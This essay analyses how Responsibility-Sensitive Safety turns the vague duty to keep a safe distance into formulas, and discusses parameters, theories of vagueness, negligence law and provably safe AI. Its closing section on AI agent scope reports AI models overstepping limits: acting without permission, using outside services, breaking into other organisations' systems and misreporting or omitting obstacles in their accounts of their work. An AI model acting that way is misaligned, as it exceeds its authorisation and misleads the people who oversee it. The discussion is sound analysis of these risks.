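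The score for the minimum gap is the actual gap minus the required one. With the baseline values at 25 m/s, a gap of 60 metres scores +1.8 and a gap of 40 metres scores −18.2. If a rule must hold for a whole journey, the score is the lowest one reached at any moment. If a car can meet a rule in two ways, the score is the higher of the two. RSS requires a safe distance either lengthwise or sideways, so a car beside another on the motorway can have a lengthwise margin of −58 metres and still score +0.5 because its sideways gap is half a metre more than required.

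The scores can be misleading when a rule combines different quantities. For example, one rule says that a car whose gap is too short must brake at 4 m/s² or more. A car can meet it with a long enough gap or hard enough braking, so its score is the higher of the two margins. If a driver 40 metres behind brakes at 3 m/s², the margins are −18.2 for the gap and −1 for the braking, so the score is −1. If a driver 58 metres behind doesn't brake at all, the margins are −0.2 and −4, so the score is −0.2. The second driver gets the better score despite ignoring the duty to brake, because a gap 20 centimetres longer would have removed that duty.

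The example also compares metres with metres per second squared. An engineer can put the margins on one scale by dividing each by a typical value, but has to choose those values. Robustness scores are therefore most useful for comparing similar situations, such as two versions of the software in the same test.

### Lines, degrees and free choices

All the models that predict braking need assumptions about other road users. An IEEE (2023) white paper describes how several safety models use the kind of assumptions listed in the IEEE standard. The table compares the approaches in this section with RSS.

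| Approach | Where the sharp line falls | What comes in degrees | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | The minimum gap, 58.2 m at 25 m/s with the baseline values | Nothing | Response time, acceleration and braking limits |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | The gap at which braking starts, 56.2 m at 25 m/s with the regulation's values | Danger from 0 to 1, and braking with it | Reaction time, three braking rates, the 2 m margin and the straight line between 0 and 1 |
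| Competent-driver model | 0.375 m from the lane centre, and two seconds to collision | Nothing | Recognition and reaction times, braking rate and both thresholds |
| Waymo's NIEON | The moment when events are surprising enough to make the driver react | How surprising the events are | What an attentive driver expects, and how much surprise triggers a reaction |
| Britain's "careful and competent" test | None in the Act | Nothing specified | Which drivers to compare with, and how to measure their safety |
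| Safety Force Field | The point at which two safety procedures conflict | The size of the conflict | The safety procedures and the function that measures the conflict |
| RSS in signal temporal logic | A score of zero, the same line as in RSS | The margin by which a drive meets or breaks a rule | The RSS values, and a scale for combining different units |

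## Does the model resolve the vagueness or move it?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to give "reasonable care" an exact meaning, and they ask regulators to supply the formulas with "reasonable values". The word they wanted to make exact therefore comes back in the instructions for using the formulas. A critic can turn this into an argument that RSS only relocates the vagueness of the driving norm:

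1. The formulas give sharp verdicts only after somebody has fixed the parameters.
2. The parameter values must be reasonable.
3. "Reasonable" is the vague word that Mobileye wanted the formulas to replace.
4. So the vagueness has moved from the driving norm into the parameters.

Suppose one car follows another at 60 metres, both travelling at 25 m/s. That distance is enough if a_max,brake is the baseline 8 m/s², but not if it is 10 m/s². The rear driver's lawyer can say that 8 is a reasonable assumption about how hard people brake. The other side can answer that a reasonable person would allow for 10, and the two are again arguing about what is reasonable.

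Mobileye invites this argument by presenting RSS as the remedy for concepts such as "dangerous situations" and "blame", which it calls subjective and open to interpretation. If the choice of values is just as subjective, RSS has not solved that problem.

### How strong are the premises?

The formulas need values for their four parameters before anyone can tell whether 60 metres is safe. Even without those values, the formulas show that a longer gap is never less safe than a shorter one at the same speeds, and that a faster rear car never needs less room. Fixing the values doesn't settle every case, because the verdict also depends on who has priority and what kind of road the cars are on.

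A regulator who picks a_max,brake has to judge what is reasonable, but the software that computes the gap and the investigator who checks it after a crash only need the number. A minimum driving age works in a similar way. Legislators try to choose a reasonable age, and people can argue indefinitely about whether 17 is too young, but the official who issues licences only checks dates of birth. The safety proof doesn't require reasonable values, since it holds whenever a_min,brake is below a_max,brake. The requirement comes from the researchers' goal of soundness, which is that RSS should agree with how people interpret the duty of care.

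"Reasonable" is less vague in the model than in tort law, though the critic also assumes otherwise. In tort law, reasonable care covers everything a driver does, and nobody could list values for it. A reasonable value of a_max,brake concerns one quantity in metres per second squared, and Weast could list values for six real vehicles. Somebody still has to decide how rare a very hard stop must be before other drivers may ignore it, but that question is much narrower than whether a driver was careful.

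Judgements about what is reasonable also shaped the formulas, a point the critic leaves out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with the maxim that a driver hit from behind is not at fault. They then imagine two cars climbing a hill slowly until the one in front rolls backwards into the other. By common sense, the front car is at fault, so they change the definition. They make a similar change for a car that reverses quickly into a parking space. When Shashua challenged his critics, he also judged the finished model by common sense, and he added that Mobileye would update it if necessary. The designers therefore still use the vague concept to judge whether the precise one is right.

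### Other places where vagueness survives

RSS computes the following distance from two speeds and four parameters, and the choice of those variables is also a judgement. The formula has no term for how bad a crash would be, so a gap is classed as unsafe whether it could lead to a bump at 2 km/h or a crash at 60 km/h. American negligence law does consider severity. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its gravity. An engineer could defend omitting severity by arguing that it is hard to predict, but would still be deciding which circumstances a careful driver should consider.

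Independent work gives some support to the variables that RSS does include. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company to turn German traffic rules into logic (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2023, *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*). The project's legal experts explained a "large enough" distance in terms of braking distance, speed and the driver's reaction time, much as RSS does. They could only partly define the term, because the shortest possible stop also depends on the road surface, the tyres, the weather and the temperature.

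The priority rules also depend on vague labels. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street but not on a faster road with a pavement, and many streets with houses, shops and fairly fast traffic fit neither description well. The label determines whether the driver must be ready for somebody to step off the kerb, so on a borderline street the model gives an exact verdict that could easily have been the opposite. A regulator could label every street on a map, but the labels for borderline streets would be arbitrary.

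The word "credible" in IEEE 2846 raises the same difficulty, since the standard attaches no rate to it. If it is credible that a car brakes at 9 m/s², it seems credible that one brakes at 9.01. After 2,100 such steps, the series reaches 30 m/s², which is physically impossible, and the definition gives no point along the way where braking stops being credible. The IEEE group's slides introduce the idea by asking what human drivers assume "based on our experience" about the car ahead, which is close to asking what a reasonable driver would expect.

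Finally, somebody has to decide when each part of the model applies. The 2017 paper has one set of rules for roads with clear routes and another for car parks, but a supermarket car park with painted lanes and arrows has features of both. People can even differ on what counts as a vehicle. Westhofen and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains the car's perception system only on vehicles with road wheels, while the lawyer who interpreted the rule also meant trams and trains. Both concepts are fairly clear, but because they differ, the car may behave illegally near rails.

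### Parameter sets as precisifications

Supervaluationism, the theory Fine favoured, counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. Each RSS parameter set supplies a precisification, because it draws a sharp line through "safe distance". In the earlier worked example, the four sets with ordinary values give minimum gaps of 30, 58, 66 and 78 metres at 25 m/s. On all four, a gap of 25 metres is unsafe and a gap of 80 metres is safe, so "25 metres is unsafe" and "80 metres is safe" are both true. A gap of 50 metres is safe only on the set in which the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², so "50 metres is safe" is neither true nor false.

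This also gives an answer to the sorites paradox. Each of the four sets has an exact shortest safe gap, so it is true that at some point one more centimetre makes the difference. But no single gap is the shortest safe one on all four sets, so this is not true of any particular gap. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that a general statement can be true when none of its instances is. For traffic law the result is quite natural, since people can agree that there must be a line before anyone decides where to put it. A regulator who then chooses 58 metres extends the meaning of "safe" without changing it, because the choice respects the clear cases.

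The German project did something close to this in software. The team wrote each traffic rule in two versions, one to detect certain compliance and one to detect certain violation. German law requires a large enough distance "generally", which allows exceptions for vehicles in a convoy and for cars setting off after a wait. The compliance version exempts only convoys, while the violation version also exempts cars travelling at 10 m/s or less. If a car outside a convoy follows another too closely at 8 m/s, the software detects neither certain compliance nor certain violation and leaves the case open.

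A program that reviews recorded drives can leave a case open, but a car on the road must either brake or not. The car could treat every doubtful case as a violation. Westhofen and colleagues lean this way, since they mainly want to be sure that a lawyer would accept whatever the system accepts. With the four RSS sets, this policy would require a gap of 78 metres, which would be safe on every precisification but which other drivers would constantly fill.

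### Which sets are admissible?

The verdicts above depend on using only those four sets. A set in which the rear car brakes harder than the front car is clearly excluded, because it can label a dangerous gap safe, as the section on the formula showed, and so gets clear cases wrong. The reasons for excluding other sets can be vague. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an infinite a_max,brake because it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic", but they don't define a normal flow. With an infinite value the minimum gap is 97 metres, so if that set were included, 80 metres would no longer be safe on every set.

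Excluding that extreme case is easy to defend, but a much smaller change has the same effect. With the other baseline values unchanged, a gap of 80 metres becomes unsafe once the response time exceeds about 1.05 seconds. The competent driver in UN Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, which would raise the minimum safe gap to 84 metres. So if 1.15 seconds is an admissible response time, 80 metres is a borderline case.

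Someone might object that the regulation's driver also brakes at 7.6 m/s², far harder than the baseline's rear car. If we use both of that driver's values and ignore the time the brakes take to build up force, the minimum falls to 40 metres. The values therefore seem to need judging as a set, but each of the four sets above changes at most one baseline value. Combining two of those changes, a response time of 1 second and an a_max,brake of 10 m/s², gives a minimum of 86 metres. Each value is acceptable in its own set, but it isn't obvious whether the combination is a sensible allowance for bad luck or an exaggeration.

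Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. "Safe" has borderline cases, and so does "borderline case of safe". A regulator could publish a list of admissible sets, but people could then ask which lists are reasonable, and so on without end. In practice, somebody with authority settles the rule by picking a value, though people can still dispute whether the rule is a good one.

### A hidden line, or degrees of safety

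In *Vagueness* (1994), the British philosopher Timothy Williamson defended epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, there is a shortest safe gap at 25 m/s on a given road, and "safe" seems vague because we don't know what that gap is. A regulator who chooses 58 metres may therefore be wrong even if nobody can ever show it. This changes the relocation argument, because RSS could not have removed the vagueness of "safe" by drawing a line if the word already had a sharp boundary. The regulator adds a line that everybody can find, which drivers can follow and police can enforce, and this is worth having even if it is a few metres from the true one.

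On other theories, truth comes in degrees, so "40 metres is safe" might be 0.42 true. The Fuzzy Safety Model in Regulation 157 is easy to read this way, since at 25 m/s it gives a gap of 40 metres a degree of danger of 0.58 and a gap of 41 metres 0.54. In the usual fuzzy logic, a sentence with "and" is as true as its less true part, so "40 metres is safe and 41 metres is not" is 0.42 true. It should be plainly false, because no admissible line between safe and unsafe could make the shorter gap safe and the longer one unsafe. Fine raised the same objection with his blob on the border of pink and red. The objection applies to the logic and not the braking, since a car can brake in proportion to danger without any theory of truth.

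Degrees don't avoid the relocation argument either, because somebody still has to choose the fuzzy model's values.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) recommends signal temporal logic for rules such as keeping a "sufficient" distance. Scores in that logic also start from a threshold, so being 2 metres inside the minimum gap is a slight breach only if the minimum is right.

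### What is gained by moving it

Even if RSS only moves the vagueness into its parameter values, that may make the vagueness easier to deal with. People who disagree about whether 60 metres is safe can struggle to find out why, whereas regulators who disagree about the RSS distance can compare the values they used. If they find that they differ only on how hard the front car might brake, for example, they can look at brake tests and recordings of emergency stops.

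The table shows how the disagreement shrinks as people settle each value in turn. In this example, they start out undecided between response times of 0.5 and 1 second, between braking rates of 4 and 6 m/s² for the rear car, and between braking rates of 8 and 10 m/s² for the front car. Both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Settled so far | Range of possible minimum gaps | Width of the range |
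|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0 to 85.9 m | 55.9 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 30.0 to 66.0 m | 36.0 m |
| Also rear braking of 4 m/s² | 58.2 to 66.0 m | 7.8 m |
| Also front braking of 8 m/s² | 58.2 m | 0 |

A manufacturer can measure the rear car's response time and test its brakes, at least on a known surface, so most of the original range depends on what engineers can find out. Less than 8 metres depends on the assumption about other drivers. This is a considerable improvement on the word "safe", which leaves all of these values open.

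The German project also suggests that vagueness confined to a few terms can affect many verdicts. Of the more than 600 terms in the rules for motorway driving, there were fewer than 60 that the team could not completely define, and it classed only about half of those as vague legal concepts. Yet only 62% of the 111 rules it formalised were complete, because the rest depended on terms without a full definition.

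Another advantage of a public number is that the rule treats two cars in the same situation alike, whereas two juries might not. If the number turns out to be wrong, a regulator can correct it for every car at once. But until somebody notices the mistake, an a_max,brake that is too low shortens the gaps of every car that uses it, whereas a jury that misjudges a gap affects one case.

A defender of RSS can also call it an explication in Carnap's sense. Carnap judged explications as more or less satisfactory, rather than right or wrong. A satisfactory one is similar enough to the old concept, exact, fruitful and reasonably simple. RSS does well on these criteria. It gives engineers a proof for a whole journey and a check that software can run many times a second, neither of which "take care" provides. On this view, it doesn't matter that "reasonable" played a part in choosing the values, just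 as it doesn't matter that zoologists used their judgement when they stopped classifying whales as fish.

Mobileye can reply to the relocation argument by treating RSS as an explication, but it can't then also cite RSS as the exact meaning of the duty of care. An explication may depart from how people interpret the law wherever the departure is fruitful, but Mobileye wanted RSS to be sound, meaning faithful to that interpretation, as well as useful. A human driver who is blamed under RSS for braking at 9 m/s² to save a child may fairly ask why a concept that is fruitful for engineers should decide who is at fault.

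### Are "assertive" and "aggressive" measurable?

Some of what drivers expect of one another depends on custom. In an editorial for Intel, Dagan (2019), a Mobileye executive, called RSS "the digital solution for the social contract" of driving. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on "what a particular society accepts". Their logic has separate symbols for reckless and non-reckless cut-ins, and a rule that any cut-in ought to be non-reckless. It leaves both symbols undefined, just as IEEE 2846 leaves its bounds undefined.

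RSS replaces the symbols with a distance, so a cut-in is reckless if it leaves less than the minimum gap. A defender can answer the social objection by saying that researchers can observe customs, which are facts about behaviour, and that regulators can choose different parameter values in different countries. The IEEE group lists support for regional differences in behaviour among the attributes of a safety model.

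Adjusting the parameters to fit local driving customs works less well than it seems, because the parameters have physical meanings. Suppose drivers in a city regularly cut in 30 metres ahead of one another at 25 m/s and nobody minds. A regulator who wants to permit this, and who keeps the other baseline values, has to set a_max,brake to about 4.6 m/s². But cars there can brake as hard as cars anywhere else, so the regulator would be expressing a tolerance for risk as a false statement about brakes, and the safety proof would no longer cover an ordinary emergency stop. It would be more honest to keep a realistic value, announce a separate, shorter distance for cutting in, and state the extra risk.

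The custom also involves more than distance. A driver who signals early, waits for a sign that the other driver has noticed, and then moves over gradually may seem polite at a gap where a sudden swerve would seem aggressive. RSS treats both maneuvers alike if the speeds and distances are the same when the gap becomes unsafe. A formal model could include such signals, but each would need its own definition.

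### Does meeting the number prove reasonable care?

Shashua wrote that with machines "we do not need to interpret their actions after the fact", because engineers can program them to follow a set pattern. Courts may still interpret those actions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American federal appeals court considered two tugboats that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but Learned Hand, who later wrote the 1947 test, held the owners liable. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt available precautions, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

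The case concerned an industry's custom, so it bears most directly on values that manufacturers choose or take from a voluntary standard. A company that uses a_max,brake = 8 m/s² because its competitors do could still lose in court if a jury thought a careful company would have allowed for 10 m/s². A value in a regulation carries more weight, but American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, not conclusive proof, since a reasonable person might have done more.

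Suppose an automated car follows a lorry at exactly the minimum gap, and its cameras show that the lorry's load is working loose. The car has met the RSS rule on following distance, but a careful human driver would drop back, and a jury could find that the car should have too. The designers could add a rule about loose loads, but they can't list in advance everything that a careful driver would notice. Meeting the distance rule shows only that the car took one kind of precaution.

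Legal scholars disagree about how well existing law suits such cases. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) describes and rejects an emerging consensus that robots will pose formidable challenges to the law of negligence and defective design. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023), Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose that negligence law, based on a duty of care, should govern everyday crashes caused by a "computer driver", while product liability keeps its usual role. If courts take this approach, "reasonable care" remains the final test for automated cars, and an RSS value is one piece of evidence about whether a car met it.

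A legislature could instead make compliance with published values a complete defence. That would remove the vague word from the trial, but the person hit by the lorry's load would lose a claim that a court might have upheld. Legislators often prefer to keep some room for judgement. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) explains that German law leaves some terms undefined to keep the legal system flexible and allow it to develop, although this creates legal uncertainty.

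Recent legislation on automated driving has also moved vagueness around, without using a formula. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the rules of the UN, the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom leave "safety" and "risk" open to interpretation. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This definition is less exact than the word it defines, because it is normally clear whether a car broke a speed limit but not whether its risk of breaking one is acceptably low.

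### What is left of the relocation claim

RSS makes the driving norm less vague. People who accept the formula agree on how any two gaps compare, and they can trace most of their remaining disagreement to measurable quantities. Some of the vagueness has moved into the parameter values, and some into the type of road, the choice of variables and the scope of the rules.

RSS changes who has to judge what is "reasonable", and when. Under the traditional norm, drivers judge it on the road and courts judge it afterwards. Under RSS with fixed parameter values, the car's software no longer has to. Regulators judge it when they choose the values, and courts may still have to after a crash. For regulators, the main remaining vagueness is how much risk to accept in return for shorter gaps, and better measurements of brakes and drivers will not settle that.

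The advantages of this arrangement depend on someone setting the values publicly, and neither IEEE 2846 nor the current German ordinance does so for following distance. If manufacturers and regulators both leave the values unpublished, the vagueness has moved from a phrase any driver could dispute to numbers outsiders cannot see.

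## What does the case show about specifications for other AI systems?

RSS has also been used as evidence in a wider argument about AI safety. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause certain harms. Critics reply that proofs work for software but not for a physical world full of unpredictable people. In 2024 David Manheim, who researches AI risk and policy, answered these critics in an online essay, using self-driving cars as his example.

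### A precedent for provable safety?

Manheim described a car that engineers would build in layers. At the bottom is a small operating-system core of a kind that engineers have already verified, which rules out whole classes of software error. Above it are sensors with measurable failure rates. RSS supplies the definition of safe driving, and Manheim adopted its idea of responsibility, so that a safe driver is one who doesn't cause harm.

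He originally claimed that if everyone on the road followed the rules, cars using RSS would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, called this false. The road might be slipperier than the car estimated, the software might misread the lane layout, or an obstruction might force the car off the marked road. The safety proof assumes that none of this happens.

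Habryka also said at first that RSS didn't mention pedestrians. He later accepted that the 2017 paper does, but called its treatment cursory because it assumes that pedestrians follow the rules too. He thought the proofs were valid in a toy world, and said that getting from there to real roads was the whole question for provably safe AI.

The paper's example of a pedestrian standing on a residential road partly bears him out. Read literally, its 50-centimetre margin lets a car pass 60 centimetres away without slowing down. A pedestrian who accelerates at 4 m/s² instead of the example's 2, then slows down as assumed, travels 1.5 metres. A regulator could choose the higher value and the proof would still hold, but cars would have to leave three times as much room.

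Manheim corrected the essay by changing "have" accidents to "cause" accidents and adding the conditions that no pedestrian jumps out where the car can't avoid them and no meteor hits the car. He also conceded that moving from the model to the road is difficult and crucial. But he kept the narrower claim that engineers can prove a car will not cause crashes. He argued that if a system counted as safe only when no harm could occur around it, the only safe AI would be a dictator who could control every outcome.

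The corrected claim depends on what "cause" means, and under RSS that can depend on the value of a_max,brake, as it did for the driver who braked for a child. Another participant raised a similar problem about oil on the road. A saboteur who pours it there is plainly at fault, but a lorry might have spilled it in an accident. If the road is icy, the city might have failed to salt it.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected more generally that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would need to measure its own ignorance perfectly. Engineers can estimate how often it misjudges familiar things, but not how it will handle things unlike any in its training data. The car would also have to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that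 holds if a stated list of assumptions holds. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they shrink the list. Manheim agreed and added the phrase to his title, though he still thought the objection didn't affect the narrow task of designing cars that don't cause crashes.

By Dietterich's measure, the machine-checked proofs of RSS made little progress. They removed doubts about the reasoning, but left the assumptions about sensors, tyres and other drivers in place. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report a similar view from safety engineers who met in April 2024, that formal methods give a "context-dependent" proof of safety, not an "absolute" one. The participants thought it unlikely that neural networks could be modelled formally, but noted successful experiments with decision-making and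 path-planning software, the part of a car that RSS covers. They considered verifying decisions in an open environment an unsolved problem.

### Guaranteed safe AI since 2024

Manheim's essay defended a broader proposal from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Critical infrastructure must meet strict safety standards. The researchers argue that some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical, and so should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to produce evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety.

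Dalrymple was already pursuing the idea at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that engineers need a model of how a system behaves, a specification of which behaviour is acceptable, and a certificate, which is checkable evidence that the system meets the specification. In RSS, the equations of motion correspond to the model, the ban on collisions to the specification, and the induction proof to the certificate.

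The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only with such guarantees. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a track for developing specialised AI systems and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably gain many of the necessary skills without specialised development.

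ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on the original approach has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites proposals for a few more projects in quarterly cycles, one of which closes on 31 October 2026.

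ARIA has therefore moved away from the kind of problem that RSS addresses, in which software controls something physical. Its reasons concern the speed of AI progress and international politics, so the move doesn't refute Manheim. Ammann still lists energy grids and transport among the later targets, but the programme hasn't yet produced a second example like RSS. One team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models, and is still testing solutions with companies.

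Properties of code are easier to prove than properties of driving because a program's text largely determines what it does, whereas proofs about driving depend on estimates of things like tyre friction. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which verified components of real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

Even so, she expects that as AI takes over the work of finding proofs, trust will rest increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions". This generalizes the relocation argument about RSS. A checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. Ammann notes that specifications include choices about acceptable risk and asks how the people affected could have a legitimate say in them, a question regulators also face when they choose a_max,brake.

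### Conditions that carried over to aircraft

Several features of driving helped Mobileye turn "keep a safe distance" into a formula with a proof, and most of them also hold for aircraft flying one behind another. Pruekprasert and Nakadai (2025), in *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors*, applied the RSS distance to air taxis and drones in reserved lanes of city airspace.

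| What made the norm tractable | Cars in a lane | Aircraft in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Few measurable quantities | Two speeds and a gap | Two speeds and a gap |
| Known physics | Braking distance grows with the square of speed | The same equations, with no wind |
| Law and habit to check against | Traffic codes, court rulings and recorded traffic | Separation rules for crewed aircraft, such as 152.4 m |
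| Bounded behaviour by others | Tyres and brakes limit how hard a car can stop | The authority that runs the corridor may set performance requirements |
| A fallback | Brake to a stop | Brake, and hover if the aircraft can |

In their scheme, operators announce when each aircraft will enter and leave the corridor. The researchers calculate the shortest interval between two entries that keeps the pair safe for the whole flight. One version uses a fixed separation distance, and the other uses the RSS distance, which changes with the speeds of the two aircraft. The researchers assume the rear aircraft brakes at 3 m/s² and the front one at up to 4 m/s², which satisfies the condition that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out of their lemma. With a one-second delay and a permitted acceleration of 3 m/s², two aircraft at 70 m/s need 347 metres between them.

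The researchers simulated each version 1,000 times in a 5-kilometre corridor. No aircraft collided in normal traffic. The researchers then made the leading aircraft brake hard for ten seconds, as if to avoid an intruder. The table gives the results for eight aircraft.

| Separation rule | Last aircraft leaves, normal traffic | Runs with a collision, emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 200 m | 141.8 s | 23.2% |
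| Fixed, 800 m | 191.1 s | 18.5% |
| Fixed, 1,200 m | 226.1 s | 0% |
| RSS | 191.1 s | 0% |

RSS let traffic through as quickly as the 800-metre rule but prevented every collision, probably because the RSS distance grows when the leader slows down. If the leader has braked to 30 m/s and the follower is still doing 75 m/s, the RSS distance is 978 metres, so the follower must already be braking. The 800-metre rule, which adds 20 metres for delay, would let it fly another 158 metres before braking.

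The authority that controls an air corridor can also set the numbers, by publishing one set of limits and admitting only aircraft that meet them. A road authority has to accept vehicles as different as a Porsche and an old lorry. The evidence so far comes only from simulation, and Pruekprasert and Nakadai assume that every aircraft can perform the proper response. An aeroplane that needs forward speed to stay airborne could not brake to a standstill. It would have to turn or climb out of the lane, which the single-lane formula doesn't cover.

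### Can "stay within scope" have a formula?

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their duty to do only what the user has authorised sounds as simple as keeping a safe distance. On 28 September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described problems with "scope authorization" in GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. In internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside services when this could be unsafe.

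Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that the company needed to find "the right line" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. RSS has the same trade-off between soundness and usefulness. An agent that asks before every step is safe but not very useful, like a car that never leaves the car park.

Neither news report defines the line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the preceding model, lists separate tests for obeying restrictions, including whether the model respects warnings and whether it declines to exploit a planted weakness. Such tests can catch clear breaches without settling where the line is.

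Suppose an employee asks an agent to fix a bug in her company's invoicing program. The agent could test its fix more thoroughly on real customer records, which are on another server that its login can also access. Whether she has authorised this depends on the wording of her request, the company's policy and whether she may see the records herself. For two cars at given speeds, the distance between them indicates the danger, but no comparable measure shows how close an action is to exceeding what the agent is authorised to do.

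AI agents also have no equivalent of the physical limits that RSS relies on. A car at 25 m/s needs tens of metres to stop, whatever its software does, but an agent can delete one file or a whole database with a single command. A correctly implemented file permission is more predictable than a tyre's grip, though, because it doesn't change with the weather.

Law is more helpful, because courts have long had to decide what people may do on behalf of others. They generally allow the steps reasonably necessary to carry out an instruction. Designers could check a formula against these rulings, as RSS was checked against the duty of care. But the rulings concern human agents, and "reasonably necessary" is as vague as "reasonable care". There are also no decades of settled custom in the use of AI agents.

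The behaviour of others is harder to bound for an AI agent than for a car on the road. IEEE 2846 sets no values for its bounds, but it names the quantities, such as the hardest braking of the vehicle in front, and engineers can measure how hard real cars brake. An agent deals with websites, other programs and people who may hide instructions in a web page to mislead it, and nobody can state a maximum for how misleading a page may be.

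The fallback transfers best to other AI systems, because an agent can usually stop and ask. But stopping can still do damage if the agent is halfway through converting a database, and it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

A designer could try to write an RSS-style rule by replacing distance with money. The user would set the largest loss she will accept, and the agent would keep enough of that budget in reserve to stop safely.

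| RSS | Scope rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the cars | Loss that the user will still accept | £100 at the start |
| Response time | n, the most actions the agent can complete before it responds | 3 |
| Limits on the rear car's acceleration and the front car's braking | c, the most that one action can cost, including its effects on outside services | £10 |
| Braking of the rear car | s, the most that it can cost to stop cleanly | £20 |

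The minimum reserve is n × c + s, or £50. If the reserve falls below that, the proper response is to start nothing new, leave the files in working order, report to the user and wait. The proof is by induction, as in RSS. The task begins with enough in reserve, and after each check either the reserve is still sufficient or the agent makes the proper response. When it has to respond, it has completed at most three actions since the last sufficient check, when the reserve was at least £50. Those actions cost up to £30, which leaves at least £20 to cover the cost of stopping, so the total loss never exceeds £100.

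This proof fails if one action can cost more than £10. In RSS, a gap always crosses the danger threshold before it reaches zero. An agent that deletes the customer database goes from a full budget to a huge loss in one step, so the proper response comes too late. The designer could require the agent to know the worst effect of each action before taking it. For a purchase, this may be little more than the price, but nobody can calculate the worst effect of an email to an angry client.

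Measuring scope in money also leaves out much of what the word means. Copying the customer records might cost nothing and still go beyond what the employee authorised. The designer could instead list the permitted operations, such as changing files in the invoicing folder and running its tests. The induction then looks trivial, because if every step is on the list, the whole task stays within it.

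The list can be wrong, however. It allows the system to delete the test that reveals the bug, because the test is in the permitted folder, but no employee would call that a repair. If the fault is in a shared file outside the folder, the list forbids correcting it, although the person who asked for the repair might well want that done. A longer list would settle these two cases, but somebody would still have to judge which other operations the request reasonably covers.

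Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. Reading a customer's address, saving it in a test file and publishing the test files might each be permitted, but together they publish the address. RSS mostly avoids this problem because a car that obeys its lowest acceleration limit obeys them all, but permissions don't combine in this way. For the induction to work here, the rule would have to depend on what the agent has already done with each piece of data, as well as its next action.

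Ammann mentions another form of specification, which limits how much more likely a harmful outcome can be than if the system did nothing. In the invoicing example, doing nothing would mean leaving the bug in place, so the agent would not be blamed for harm that would have happened anyway. Someone would still have to list the harmful outcomes, and the model would have to predict how likely each one is.

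The user's permission isn't always enough, either, because the employee can't authorise an agent to enter another company's computers. According to Mint, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 while working on a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites with similar, less extensive techniques. A scope rule therefore needs to know whether each system's owner has given permission, much as RSS needs to know who has right of way.

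Stopping to ask also works only if the agent reports accurately. According to Reuters, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did not correctly disclose its actions. A user who relies on such a report may approve the next step on false information, just as a car with a faulty speed sensor computes the wrong safe distance. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.
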